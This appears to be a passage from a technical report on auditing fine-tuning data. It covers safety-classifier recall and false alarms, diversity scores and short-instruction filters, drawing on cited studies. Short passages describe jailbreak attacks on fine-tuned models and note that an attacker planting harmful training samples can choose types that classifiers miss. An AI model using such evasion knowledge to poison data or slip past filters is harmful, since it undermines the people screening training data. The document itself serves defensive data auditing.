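Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms can sharply lower recall. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a safety classifier that reasons before it answers. At the default threshold, its average recall over nine tests was 76.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. When they raised the threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 1% of harmless texts, recall fell to 13.8%. Without the reasoning step, recall at the same 1% limit was 40.0%. With reasoning, the classifier produced mostly probabilities close to 0 or 1, even when it was wrong, so a higher threshold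 could not separate mistakes from correct verdicts.

One of the nine tests used BeaverTails, a large collection of human-labeled question-and-answer pairs made for safety training. The reasoning classifier's recall on it was 71.0% at the default threshold, 20.8% at a 3% false-alarm rate and 8.4% at a 1% rate, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Users can't always choose the threshold. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that some closed services, including GPT-4's, do not give developers the probabilities needed to test different thresholds. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing product, criticises this as too rigid. But Qwen3Guard's weights are public, so a team should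 be able to read the probability of each label, as Hu did with four other open classifiers.

### How accurate current classifiers are

The table gives F1 scores on three tests. ToxicChat consists of queries that people typed into a public chatbot. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF consist of question-answer pairs written for safety training, so they are closer to fine-tuning data. Most of the figures come from the Qwen Team, which was comparing its own product with rivals. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the ToxicChat figure comes from OpenAI and the other two come from a comparison by Lenin and colleagues.

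| Classifier | ToxicChat (instructions) | BeaverTails (responses) | SafeRLHF (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 53.8 | 67.9 | 45.2 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 51.3 | 68.6 | 42.5 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 72.9 | 67.6 | 52.6 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 70.8 | 84.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict | 68.9 | 86.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, loose | 82.8 | 85.5 | 64.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 79.9 | 83.8 | 63.8 |

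Newer or larger classifiers are not reliably better. Qwen3Guard's loose mode scores 14 points higher than its strict mode on ToxicChat but 6 points lower on SafeRLHF, because the people who labelled the two datasets had different thresholds for what counts as harmful. A classifier can lose points just because its policy differs from the test's.

Lenin and colleagues report 81.7 on SafeRLHF for HaloGuard 2.0, well above every score in the table. But they used the model's errors on the test benchmarks to design extra training data, so its lead may not hold on new data. Its error rates also vary widely between benchmarks at one fixed threshold. It missed 30.1% of harmful responses and flagged 4.9% of harmless ones on WildGuardTest, but missed 7.9% and flagged 27.0% on Aegis 2.0, a benchmark from Nvidia.

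Some of these errors are partly due to the labels. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their model and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to disagreements over policy. These shares may be too high because they were judging their own model.

Hu, who had no classifier to promote, tested general models and dedicated classifiers on the same items from seven benchmarks, about 200 from each, half of them harmful. Most items were prompts, statements or dialogues, and only the BeaverTails items were clearly question-answer pairs. Given the same instructions, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini missed 19.4% of the harmful items and flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones, while the older gpt-4.1-mini missed 24.9% and flagged 5.7%. The dedicated classifiers raised fewer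 false alarms on average than the general models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, the main type of error reversed in 4 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations tested, from too many flags to too few or vice versa.

Precision on a balanced test is also a poor guide to precision on a real dataset, where harmful samples are usually rare. Qwen2.5-7B, one of Hu's general models, had a recall of 73.9% and a false-alarm rate of 15.1%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, those rates give a precision of 83%. In a dataset of 1,000 samples with 20 harmful ones, they would give 15 correct flags and 148 false ones, a precision of 9%. An F1 score from a balanced benchmark has the same problem because it is calculated from precision and recall.

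### Harmless text that gets flagged

False alarms are concentrated in text that sounds dangerous. *Exstill* (2026), which also offers its own classifier, compared gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. The models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the prompts.

Trained classifiers still respond to suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on harmless prompts that contained one, two or three words typical of attacks on a model. Granite, IBM's classifier, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%.

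Ordinary text on a sensitive subject causes fewer false flags. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the smallest Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.4% of harmless clinical questions and the smallest ShieldGemma flagged 1.3%. A dataset of recipes and travel tips should get even fewer false flags, but a dataset for a security or medical assistant could lose a noticeable part of its most useful material if the team deletes every flagged sample without reading it.

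Training a model to raise fewer false alarms can also make it miss more harmful samples. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the model had learned to classify whole topics as safe.

### Weaker languages

Recall can fall sharply outside English. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, the Qwen Team measured an F1 of 93.9 for WildGuard in English, 80.3 in Spanish and 17.3 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model in strict mode dropped much less, from 92.1 in English to 88.4 in Arabic, and averaged 83.9 over 30 less common languages. For responses, which matter more in fine-tuning data, WildGuard dropped from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, and Llama Guard 4 from 66.4 to 46.8.

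OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard's multilingual performance on translated exam questions, which measure general knowledge, and cautions that they do not directly assess classification under a policy. A team with samples in Swahili or Yoruba would therefore have to run its own test.

### A direct test on fine-tuning data

In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how well classifiers filter harmful samples out of fine-tuning data. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who designed NovelSum.) They kept only the harmful pairs from the training part of BeaverTails, removed near-duplicates and drew 1,500 at random from the remaining 9,795 to contaminate several fine-tuning datasets. They then ran five moderation methods to see how many of the 1,500 each would filter out.

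| Method | Harmful samples removed | Recall | Left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,108 | 73.9% | 392 |
| WildGuard | 1,075 | 71.7% | 425 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 860 | 57.3% | 640 |
| ShieldGemma | 771 | 51.4% | 729 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 602 | 40.1% | 898 |

The best method missed more than a quarter of the harmful samples. When Yang, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned models on data containing those 392 samples, the models generally answered more harmful questions than before.

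The test has no harmless samples, so it can't measure false alarms, and a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The totals also don't show how much the tools' misses overlap, so running both GPT-4o and WildGuard might have caught nearly all of the 1,500 samples or hardly more than GPT-4o did alone. It is also unclear whether the tools judged the questions alone or together with the answers. Yang, Tao and colleagues describe them as filtering harmful questions, but the BeaverTails labels apply to question-answer pairs. If the tools saw only the questions, some of the misses may be mild questions with harmful answers.

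All five methods are old, and a current frontier model might well beat GPT-4o. Newer dedicated classifiers probably offer less of an improvement. On BeaverTails responses, Qwen3Guard's F1 is only about 2 points above that of WildGuard, which missed 28% of the samples here. A recall of 74% is a reasonable estimate for English data with fairly explicit harm, but it is too high for much other data.

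### What a count of flags means

Suppose 20 of the team's 1,000 samples are really harmful, and the classifier has 74% recall and a false-alarm rate of 2%. On average it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14.8 | 5.2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 19.6 | 960.4 | 980 |
| Total | 34.4 | 965.6 | 1,000 |

Screening flags about 34 samples, of which about 15 are harmful, and misses about 5 other harmful samples. Precision is 43%, so a team that deletes every flagged sample will lose more harmless samples than harmful ones.

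The 2% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one for a classifier with 74% recall. On BeaverTails, the classifier that Chegini and colleagues trained reached 71% recall only by wrongly flagging 14% of harmless samples. But the rate may be lower on an ordinary instruction dataset, because fewer of its harmless samples are about sensitive subjects than in safety benchmarks, where most are.

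The team's report has 14 flags, not 34. With a 2% false-alarm rate, a dataset of 1,000 harmless samples would produce about 20 flags on average, and 14 or fewer about one time in ten. The count is therefore compatible with a dataset that has no harmful samples, and also with one where all 14 flags are correct.

Somebody has to read the 14 samples to find out. Each one that the reader confirms as harmful then implies some number of missed ones, which depends on the recall $r$:

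$$\text{expected misses} \approx \text{confirmed harmful samples} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

If all 14 flagged samples are harmful and recall is 74%, about 5 other harmful samples were missed. At 40% recall the number is 21, and at 10% it is 126.

### What zero flags proves

A report with no harmful flags looks like the best possible result. If a dataset contains $k$ harmful samples and the classifier misses each one independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of them is

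$$P(\text{no harmful sample flagged}) = (1-r)^k$$

A classifier with 74% recall would miss both of two harmful samples 6.8% of the time and all of three 1.8% of the time, so zero flags would be surprising if the dataset had three or more harmful samples. With a weaker classifier, zero flags would be much weaker evidence that the dataset has fewer than three.

| Recall | Harmful samples needed before zero flags has a chance below 5% |
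|---|---|
| 74% | 3 |
| 57% | 4 |
| 51% | 5 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |

A classifier with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 20 of 1,000 harmless samples on average. Since this one flagged none, its false-alarm rate on this dataset must be far lower. The samples may all cover a topic that is easy to recognize as harmless, such as baking. But the threshold for flagging may also be very high, in which case recall is probably far below 74%.

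### Why misses cluster by type

The calculation for zero flags assumes that the classifier misses each harmful sample independently. In practice, a classifier tends to miss samples for reasons that apply to a whole type of harm. The policy may omit that type, the training data may contain few examples of it, or the samples may be in a language the classifier handles badly.

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and Hu found that the model missed most of the harmful BeaverTails items. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, its smallest version blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions. But in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which tested prompts for misinformation, the much larger 27-billion-parameter version labelled only 6% of the English prompts unsafe and none of those in Igbo. WildGuard also did poorly on politically sensitive prompts in Chinese, with an F1 of 17.8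 compared with 88.6 for Qwen3Guard, though the Qwen Team had written both the policy and the test.

When a classifier's misses are concentrated in one type of harm, zero flags can be very weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of most types of harm but only 10% of one type. If that type makes up 27% of the harmful samples in a test, the overall recall is about 74%. Now suppose the team's dataset has 20 harmful samples, all of the poorly detected type. If each sample independently had a 74% chance of being caught, the chance of zero flags would be about two in a trillion. With the actual recall of 10% for that type, the chance is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%.

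In a small dataset, a classifier that misses one harmful sample is especially likely to miss others, because the data often comes from one source or a few templates and the harmful samples are likely to resemble each other. Someone who plants harmful samples can also choose a type that common classifiers miss. Safety-degrading samples are even harder to flag because they contain no visible harm for a classifier to detect.

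To look for weak spots in the classifier, a team can add a few dozen known harmful samples of each type it worries about and count how many of each type the classifier flags. The team must remove the added samples before training.

### Checking a random sample by hand

A person who reads randomly chosen samples does not depend on the classifier's policy or training data. If the reader finds nothing harmful in $n$ samples, a standard result called the rule of three gives an upper limit for the harmful share of the dataset. Let $p$ be that share. The chance of drawing $n$ harmless samples is $(1-p)^n$, and setting it to 5% gives

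$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A hundred clean samples therefore still allow about 3%, or roughly 30 harmful samples in a dataset of 1,000.

This is almost the same as the 29 for a classifier with 10% recall, because someone who reads a random tenth of a dataset will find, on average, a tenth of its harmful samples. Random selection is better than such a classifier in that it does not systematically skip one type of harm. Selecting only from unflagged samples makes the check more useful, because it then measures what the classifier missed.

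A stricter limit requires reading many more samples. For a limit of 0.5%, the rule requires reading 600 samples and finding none harmful, although about 450 are enough in a dataset of only 1,000 because they make up nearly half of it. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every harmful sample, such as a wrong dose in a long medical answer.

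## Whether diversity scores predict how well the tuned model performs

A team can check a harm flag by reading the sample, but to judge whether a diversity score of 0.62 is good enough, it needs to know whether datasets with higher scores produce better models. To find out, researchers build many datasets of the same size, score each one, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same starting model on each, and run all the tuned models through the same benchmarks. They then calculate how closely the diversity scores correlate with the benchmark results.

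The two common correlation coefficients are Pearson's and Spearman's. Pearson's is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no straight-line relation. Spearman's is Pearson's calculated on ranks instead of values, so it depends only on how closely the two orders agree.

### The NovelSum experiments

Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test to compare NovelSum with 11 older scores. They drew datasets of 10,000 samples, most of them from a pool that combined WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat, three large collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. They chose some datasets at random and others with methods that seek variety:

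- K-means sorts the pool into clusters and takes the same number of samples from each.
- K-Center-Greedy keeps adding the sample farthest from those already chosen.
- Repr Filter adds samples at random but skips any that are too similar to one already chosen.
- QDIT adds whichever sample most improves the facility location score.

They also drew five datasets from single sources, including Alpaca and Dolly, and made low-diversity datasets by copying a few samples many times.

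They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and tested the results on MT-bench, which uses conversations of several turns, and AlpacaEval, which uses single requests. GPT-4 graded both. To combine the benchmarks, they converted each result to a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and added the two:

$$P = z_{\text{MT-bench}} + z_{\text{AlpacaEval}}$$

They report 53 datasets for LLaMA, but the true number may be 50, because the runs in their detailed table add up to 53 only if you include three datasets that they say they left out of the correlations. They then repeated the experiment with 25 datasets on Qwen-2.5-7B. Each figure below is the average of the Pearson and Spearman coefficients.

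| Score | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Mean distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Higher type-token ratios went with slightly worse performance on both models, so the ratio is no use for choosing between datasets. Most of the embedding-based scores predicted performance fairly well on LLaMA and less well on Qwen. Facility location had almost no predictive value on Qwen, where its values hardly varied. The best Qwen models came from the datasets selected by K-Center-Greedy, which had the lowest coverage. A dataset of 1,000 samples copied ten times each scored slightly higher than one of 10,000 random samples.

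### How much the copied samples matter

Nearly half of the LLaMA datasets (24) consisted of copied samples. Training made three passes over each dataset, so a model given 100 copies of each of 100 samples was trained on every sample 300 times. Models trained on copied samples performed much worse than those trained on randomly selected ones, with an average *P* of −1.35 compared with 1.20. Some of this gap may be due to memorising rather than to a narrow range of topics. Whatever the cause, a score can correlate highly with performance in this experiment largely by detecting copies, which a simple duplicate check would also find.

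Mean distance correlated strongly with performance even though it barely changes with most copying. Three datasets repeated a single sample and had a mean distance of 0, while all the others were between 0.58 and 0.79. Points that far from the rest can produce a high Pearson coefficient almost by themselves. The Qwen experiment had no datasets with so few distinct samples, which may be one reason the correlation fell to 0.51.

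A team is more likely to compare datasets that are all reasonably varied. The experiment comes closest to this when it compares random selection with the four methods listed above, all of which drew from the same pool. The published averages for these five give the following Pearson correlations.

| Score | Five selections, LLaMA-3-8B | Five selections, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | −0.07 | 0.81 |
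| Facility location | 0.02 | −0.83 |
| Vendi score | −0.13 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.79 | 0.78 |

With only five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so these figures are weak evidence. Still, the three older scores have no visible relation to performance on LLaMA and give conflicting results on Qwen. Only NovelSum has a similar positive correlation on both models. It seems to have some predictive value even among good datasets, though less than a correlation of 0.97 suggests.

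Differences in quality between sources may also have inflated the correlations. Yang and colleagues assumed all the sources were of similar average quality, and they limited the single-source datasets to one run each in case this was wrong. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets had low NovelSum scores and produced weak LLaMA models, with *P* at 0.07 and −0.14, but the models may have been weak because the responses in those datasets were worse.

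### A new score and its settings

Yang and colleagues varied NovelSum's proximity weight and density factor one at a time on LLaMA.

| Version of NovelSum | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.97 |
| Proximity weight removed | 0.55 |
| Proximity weight squared | 0.81 |
| Density factor removed | 0.91 |
| Density factor at full strength | 0.76 |

NovelSum scored 0.76 without the proximity weight, worse than the plain mean distance. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the standard settings, so they may have based them partly on the LLaMA results. The 0.90 on Qwen is therefore a better guide to how NovelSum would do on a new model, although that test used the same pool and benchmarks.

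Yang and colleagues also used NovelSum to select data, adding whichever sample was most novel until they had 10,000. This is a harder test than correlation because a flawed score can stop predicting performance when someone selects for it directly. The LLaMA models trained on these selections still performed best, with an average *P* of 1.55, compared with 1.32 for K-means, the best of the older methods, and 1.20 for random selection. They scored 6.47 on MT-bench, against 6.18 for random selection, and 78.07 on AlpacaEval, against 75.47. This is good evidence for NovelSum, but it comes from the score's designers and from three runs on one model.

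Other new scores have also performed well in their designers' own tests. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.973 between its diversity score and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That test doesn't rely on a model to grade the answers, but it covered only seven datasets and one narrow skill. Even if the seven datasets are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to nearly 1.

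### Instructions, responses and length

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, found much weaker correlations for most standard scores. They collected 117,000 instructions from Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and LIMA and had Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron write new responses to all of them, so that differences in response quality would not distort the results. They then built series of datasets, usually seven per series, ranging from the least to the most diverse selection they could make. Some series varied the number of topics, some the number of descriptive tags, and some the number of distinct mid-frequency tokens. They built separate series for instructions and for responses.

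Most of the models started from Llama-2-7B. A judge model compared their answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random samples, and a score of 50 meant that the two were equally good. For the datasets of 10,000, Li and colleagues published these Pearson correlations with the judge's scores:

| Measure | Calculated on instructions | Calculated on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.36 | −0.47 |
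| Share of distinct two-word runs | −0.14 | −0.41 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.11 | −0.44 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Token entropy | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Average length | −0.21 | 0.73 |

Of the diversity scores for instructions, Self-BLEU has the highest correlation with model performance, at 0.42, but the direction of the relation is unclear. A lower Self-BLEU means greater diversity, so taken literally, the positive correlation means that datasets with more repetitive instructions produced better models. Li and colleagues treat it as support for diverse instructions without saying whether they reversed the sign. If they did, more diverse instructions went with better models, but Self-BLEU accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the models' scores (0.42² ≈ 0.18).

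Token entropy measures how evenly a dataset uses its tokens. For responses, its correlation with model performance rose from 0.58 at 10,000 samples to 0.62 at 20,000 and 0.76 at 30,000. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model learning only from response tokens, so variety there gives it more varied material. But models got worse as the token entropy of the instructions increased, at all three dataset sizes. This fits the negative result for the type-token ratio in the NovelSum experiments.

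Response length predicted performance better than any of the diversity scores, and this complicates the result for entropy. Long responses have room for more unusual tokens, so they may raise the entropy of a dataset. They may also teach the model to give longer and fuller answers, which a judge may prefer. Entropy and performance would then rise together even if token variety did nothing. The partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for length:

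$$r_{dp\cdot l} = \frac{r_{dp} - r_{dl}\,r_{pl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{dl}^2)(1-r_{pl}^2)}}$$

Suppose entropy, the measure of diversity, has a correlation of 0.7 with length. Given correlations with performance of 0.58 for entropy and 0.73 for length, the partial correlation between entropy and performance, controlling for length, is only 0.14.

Li and colleagues tested for this problem by building another series that increased token variety in the responses while keeping their average length close to 500 tokens. Performance still rose at about the same rate, so length doesn't account for the effect of token variety in their data. Because length didn't vary, the test can't show whether it has an effect of its own. The result also doesn't support the other diversity scores, and it may not hold for datasets where nobody has controlled the length.

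Li and colleagues used the same Nemotron model to write the training responses and judge the tuned models, so its verdicts might favour models that imitate it more closely. But they found that Nemotron reversed GPT-4 Turbo's verdict in only 8% of 500 comparisons, and that GPT-4o and a Qwen model gave similar trends. Greater token variety in responses was also associated with better results on MMLU and LiveBench, which don't rely on a model's judgement.

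### Does selecting for diversity beat choosing at random?

If diversity improves models, a method that selects for it should beat random selection from the same pool. On Qwen, all four of the older methods that Yang and colleagues tested had a higher *P* than random selection, between 1.06 and 1.45 compared with 0.87. On LLaMA, random selection scored 1.20, which was higher than Repr Filter (1.05) and slightly lower than QDIT (1.25).

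Yang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers also found selection methods doing worse than random selection. In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) describe a study by Diddee and Ippolito in which many sophisticated methods barely beat random sampling under realistic conditions. But Mirza and colleagues object that most such comparisons select data from a single source, while teams in practice often have several.

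*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tests five methods that pick samples by difficulty and finds random selection "consistently competitive" and often the best. This is evidence against selecting for difficulty, not against selecting for diversity. Random selection may do well because it preserves the variety of the pool, as the paper's subtitle suggests by stressing coverage over difficulty.

The largest reported gains over random selection come from methods that combine diversity with other criteria. In *D3*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) select samples by multiplying three numbers: a sample's distance from the nearest one already chosen, its difficulty for the model, and another model's rating of its reliability. They selected 5% of each of three datasets (about 2,600 samples for Alpaca) and compared the tuned models with models trained on the full datasets. A score above 1 means the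 model trained on the smaller selection did better.

| Dataset | Random 5% | Difficulty alone | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| AlpacaGPT4 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| WizardLM | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

D3 clearly beats random selection on all three. But an older method that selects only by difficulty achieves roughly 60 to 70% of that improvement, and some of the rest may come from the reliability rating, so the figures don't show how much diversity contributes. The results of *H-MSAE* (2026) don't isolate the effect of diversity either, because it selects 50,000 samples from a pool of 939,000 by a combination of quality and coverage. Its models beat those trained on a random 50,000 and those trained on the whole pool at all three scales tested.

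For diversity alone, the best result is still the NovelSum selection on LLaMA, at 1.55 against 1.20. Other methods may gain so little because a random selection from a broad pool is already varied. Yang and colleagues' random selections, for example, were spread fairly evenly over the pool's clusters. Selecting for diversity can gain more when the pool is full of near-copies or dominated by a single subject.

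The choice of data source made a bigger difference than the choice of selection method. On LLaMA, the four older methods and random selection from the mixed pool scored within 0.27 of each other, while random selection from the mixed pool beat random selection from Alpaca by 1.13. A team deciding which of two datasets to buy is choosing between sources. A diversity score may help with that choice, but the datasets are also likely to differ in quality.

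### Applying the results to 1,000 samples

All the correlations from Yang and colleagues come from datasets of 10,000 samples, and Li and colleagues tested datasets of 10,000 to 30,000. Neither group tested 1,000, the size of the hypothetical team's dataset, and the trends Li and colleagues found don't settle what would happen at that size. Going from the fewest to the most instruction topics raised the judge's score by about 2.4 points with 10,000 samples and 1.5 points with 30,000, so topic variety might matter more in a smaller set. But the gain from token variety in responses rose from 5.4 points with 10,000 samples to 10.1 with 30,000.

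The choice of models also limits how widely the results apply. Both groups trained general assistants from models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A team that starts from a finished chat model may gain less from variety, because the model can already handle a wide range of requests. Yang and colleagues also warn that specialised tasks such as extracting information may need a different kind of diversity. Their data had no short samples, so their correlations are weak evidence about a dataset of short exchanges.

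On this evidence, the team's mean distance of 0.62 is almost no help in predicting how well the tuned model will perform. A NovelSum score would be more informative, but only if it were compared fairly with another dataset's score.

### No correlation with safety

Neither group measured whether the tuned models refused harmful requests. No published study appears to have correlated diversity scores with how often tuned models comply with such requests across many otherwise comparable datasets, though three have examined similar questions.

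In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on six datasets and attacked the resulting models with prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. They then tested whether attack success correlated with features of the data, including the type-token ratio. But the datasets ranged from 476 to 52,002 samples, and two of them consisted of harmful material. Attacks succeeded 42.5% and 61.7% of the time on the models trained on those two, and between 20.0% and 21.7% of the time on the other four. Almost any feature that distinguished the two harmful datasets would therefore seem to predict safety. With only six datasets, a Spearman correlation also has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of a false positive grows with each extra feature the researchers test.

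The design can reveal little about diversity. In a rough calculation, the type-token ratio of each whole dataset (its vocabulary size divided by its total number of tokens) has a Spearman correlation of about −0.41 with the attack success rate. This correlation is far from significant, so it is only weak evidence that richer vocabulary goes with a safer model. The ratio also depends heavily on dataset size, and the three smallest datasets have the three highest ratios.

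In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) deliberately varied diversity by having either one model or several write responses to the questions in Dolly. They then fine-tuned Llama chat models on the results and tested them with harmful questions. They conclude that the diversity of the sources and the size of the models that wrote the responses jointly affect how well safeguards hold up. The study compares only a few conditions, and it doesn't show whether a higher diversity score predicts a safer model.

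*Less is Enough* (2026) correlates diversity scores with one safety-related result, how well a tuned model detects toxic text. The share of distinct words had a correlation of −0.58, scores based on embedding distances correlated weakly and inconsistently, and the paper's own measure of task-relevant features reached 0.93. But a model that detects toxic text well can still write it on request.

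## Short-instruction rules and training comparisons by length

The last figure in the hypothetical team's report is the count of 38 samples whose instructions are too short. This is the easiest of the three checks to calculate. A program counts the words, characters or tokens in one field of each sample and flags the sample if the count falls below a threshold $T$:

$$\text{flag sample } i \quad \text{if} \quad \text{length}(\text{field}_i) < T$$

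A short-instruction check requires choosing a unit of length, a field to measure and a threshold. The table shows the results of applying Alpaca's four-word minimum to four samples, first counting the instruction alone and then the instruction and input together.

| Sample | Usable? | Words in instruction | Flag? | Words in both fields | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Define entropy." | Yes | 2 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
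| "Fix this", with no input | No | 2 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| "Translate:", with 300 words of French as input | Yes | 1 | Yes | 301 | No |
| "Write a detailed summary of the following poem in the form of a table that the customer should calculate before the temperature was chosen." | No | 24 | No | 24 | No |

Counting only the instruction gives the right answer for one of the four samples, and counting both fields gives the right answer for two. The third sample does not state the target language, but an English response makes the language clear.

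No word-count threshold can separate "Define entropy" from "Fix this", because both have two words. A character threshold doesn't help much either, since "Define pi" is complete at 9 characters and "Improve this" is incomplete at 12. "Fix this" is incomplete because "this" refers to nothing, but it would be a good instruction if the input held a broken paragraph. "Summarize the main argument of the following article in two sentences" has the same fault when the article is missing, yet at 11 words it passes every minimum mentioned so far. A team could find both by searching for samples that have an empty input and an instruction containing "this", "above" or "the following", though this would also wrongly flag some complete instructions, such as "What happened on this day in 1969?"

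Counting words by splitting text at spaces also fails for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which normally have no spaces between words. A program that does this would count "请把下面的文章翻译成英文，并解释其中的成语。" as one word, while the English equivalent, "Translate the following article into English and explain the idioms in it.", has 12. A team that applied an English word limit to a Chinese dataset would flag nearly every sample. Counting characters instead requires a new threshold, since the Chinese sentence has 22 characters and the English one 74. Token counts also vary, because a tokenizer may split the same request into many more pieces in one language than in another. It is safest to set a separate threshold for each language after looking at the samples that would fall below it.

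### Training on the longest and the shortest responses

Some short samples make poor training data, but most of the good evidence for this concerns short responses. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca samples with the longest responses, and separately on the 1,000 with the longest responses from Evol-Instruct, the 70,000-sample dataset behind WizardLM. They compared these models with ones trained on LIMA, on the full datasets, and on the 1,000 samples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated highest. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 judged the models' answers to 1,030 test instructions. Against LIMA, the model trained on the longest Alpaca responses won 46.3% of GPT-4's comparisons and lost 28.3%, although nobody had curated its data by hand. GPT-3.5 Turbo had given most of these Alpaca samples only 3.5 out of 5.

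The same paper compares the longest responses with the shortest and with 1,000 chosen at random. PaLM-2 judged the head-to-head comparisons, and GPT-4 gave the MT-Bench scores, which run from 1 to 10. OpenHermes is a collection of about a million samples from many sources.

| Source | Longest against shortest: wins, losses | Longest against random: wins, losses | MT-Bench: shortest | MT-Bench: random | MT-Bench: longest |
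|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 97.0%, 0.4% | 72.1%, 9.9% | 1.78 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Evol-Instruct | 93.4%, 1.7% | 39.7%, 31.2% | 2.34 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| OpenHermes | 95.9%, 0.6% | 84.3%, 5.3% | 1.46 | 4.06 | 4.18 |

Models trained on a random selection of responses score 1.7 to 2.6 points higher on MT-Bench than models trained on the shortest ones. Training on the longest responses adds less than a quarter of a point over random selection. A dataset of only very short responses is clearly bad, but an ordinary mixture comes close to the best result on this benchmark.

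A judge model may favor long answers regardless of quality, so Zhao and colleagues ran several checks. In one, they prevented two of the rival models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which evened out the lengths, and both judges still preferred the long-response model. This check is weak because a model forced to keep writing may only add padding. A better check used Mistral-7B and changed the lengths by asking for longer or shorter answers in the prompt. Both judges again preferred the long-response model when its answers averaged 184 tokens and those of the model trained on all of Alpaca averaged 197. Human evaluators, told to ignore length, also preferred the long-response model to the full-Alpaca model, in 71.0% of 425 votes.

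These checks make it unlikely that the judges' preference for longer answers explains the whole gain over the full Alpaca dataset. The win over LIMA is less certain. The two models' answers were similar in length on the main test sets, but on AlpacaEval the long-response model's answers were a third longer. LIMA won when both models started from Llama-2-13B. On benchmarks that don't use a judge, LIMA raised Llama-2-7B's average from 53.1% to 55.9%, while the longest Alpaca samples raised it by only about one point.

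Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested both extremes on Alpaca, WizardLM and Dolly. (The similarly titled paper that found random selection hard to beat is a different work.) GPT-4 compared each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a model won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. Shen then calculated

$$\text{winning score} = 1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

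so that 0 means losing every comparison, 1 means breaking even and 2 means winning them all. The 1,000 Alpaca samples with the longest responses scored 1.45 against the full dataset. The shortest responses scored 0.15 for Alpaca, 0.19 for WizardLM and 0.21 for Dolly. Even a score of 0.21 means that the model lost at least 79% of its comparisons.

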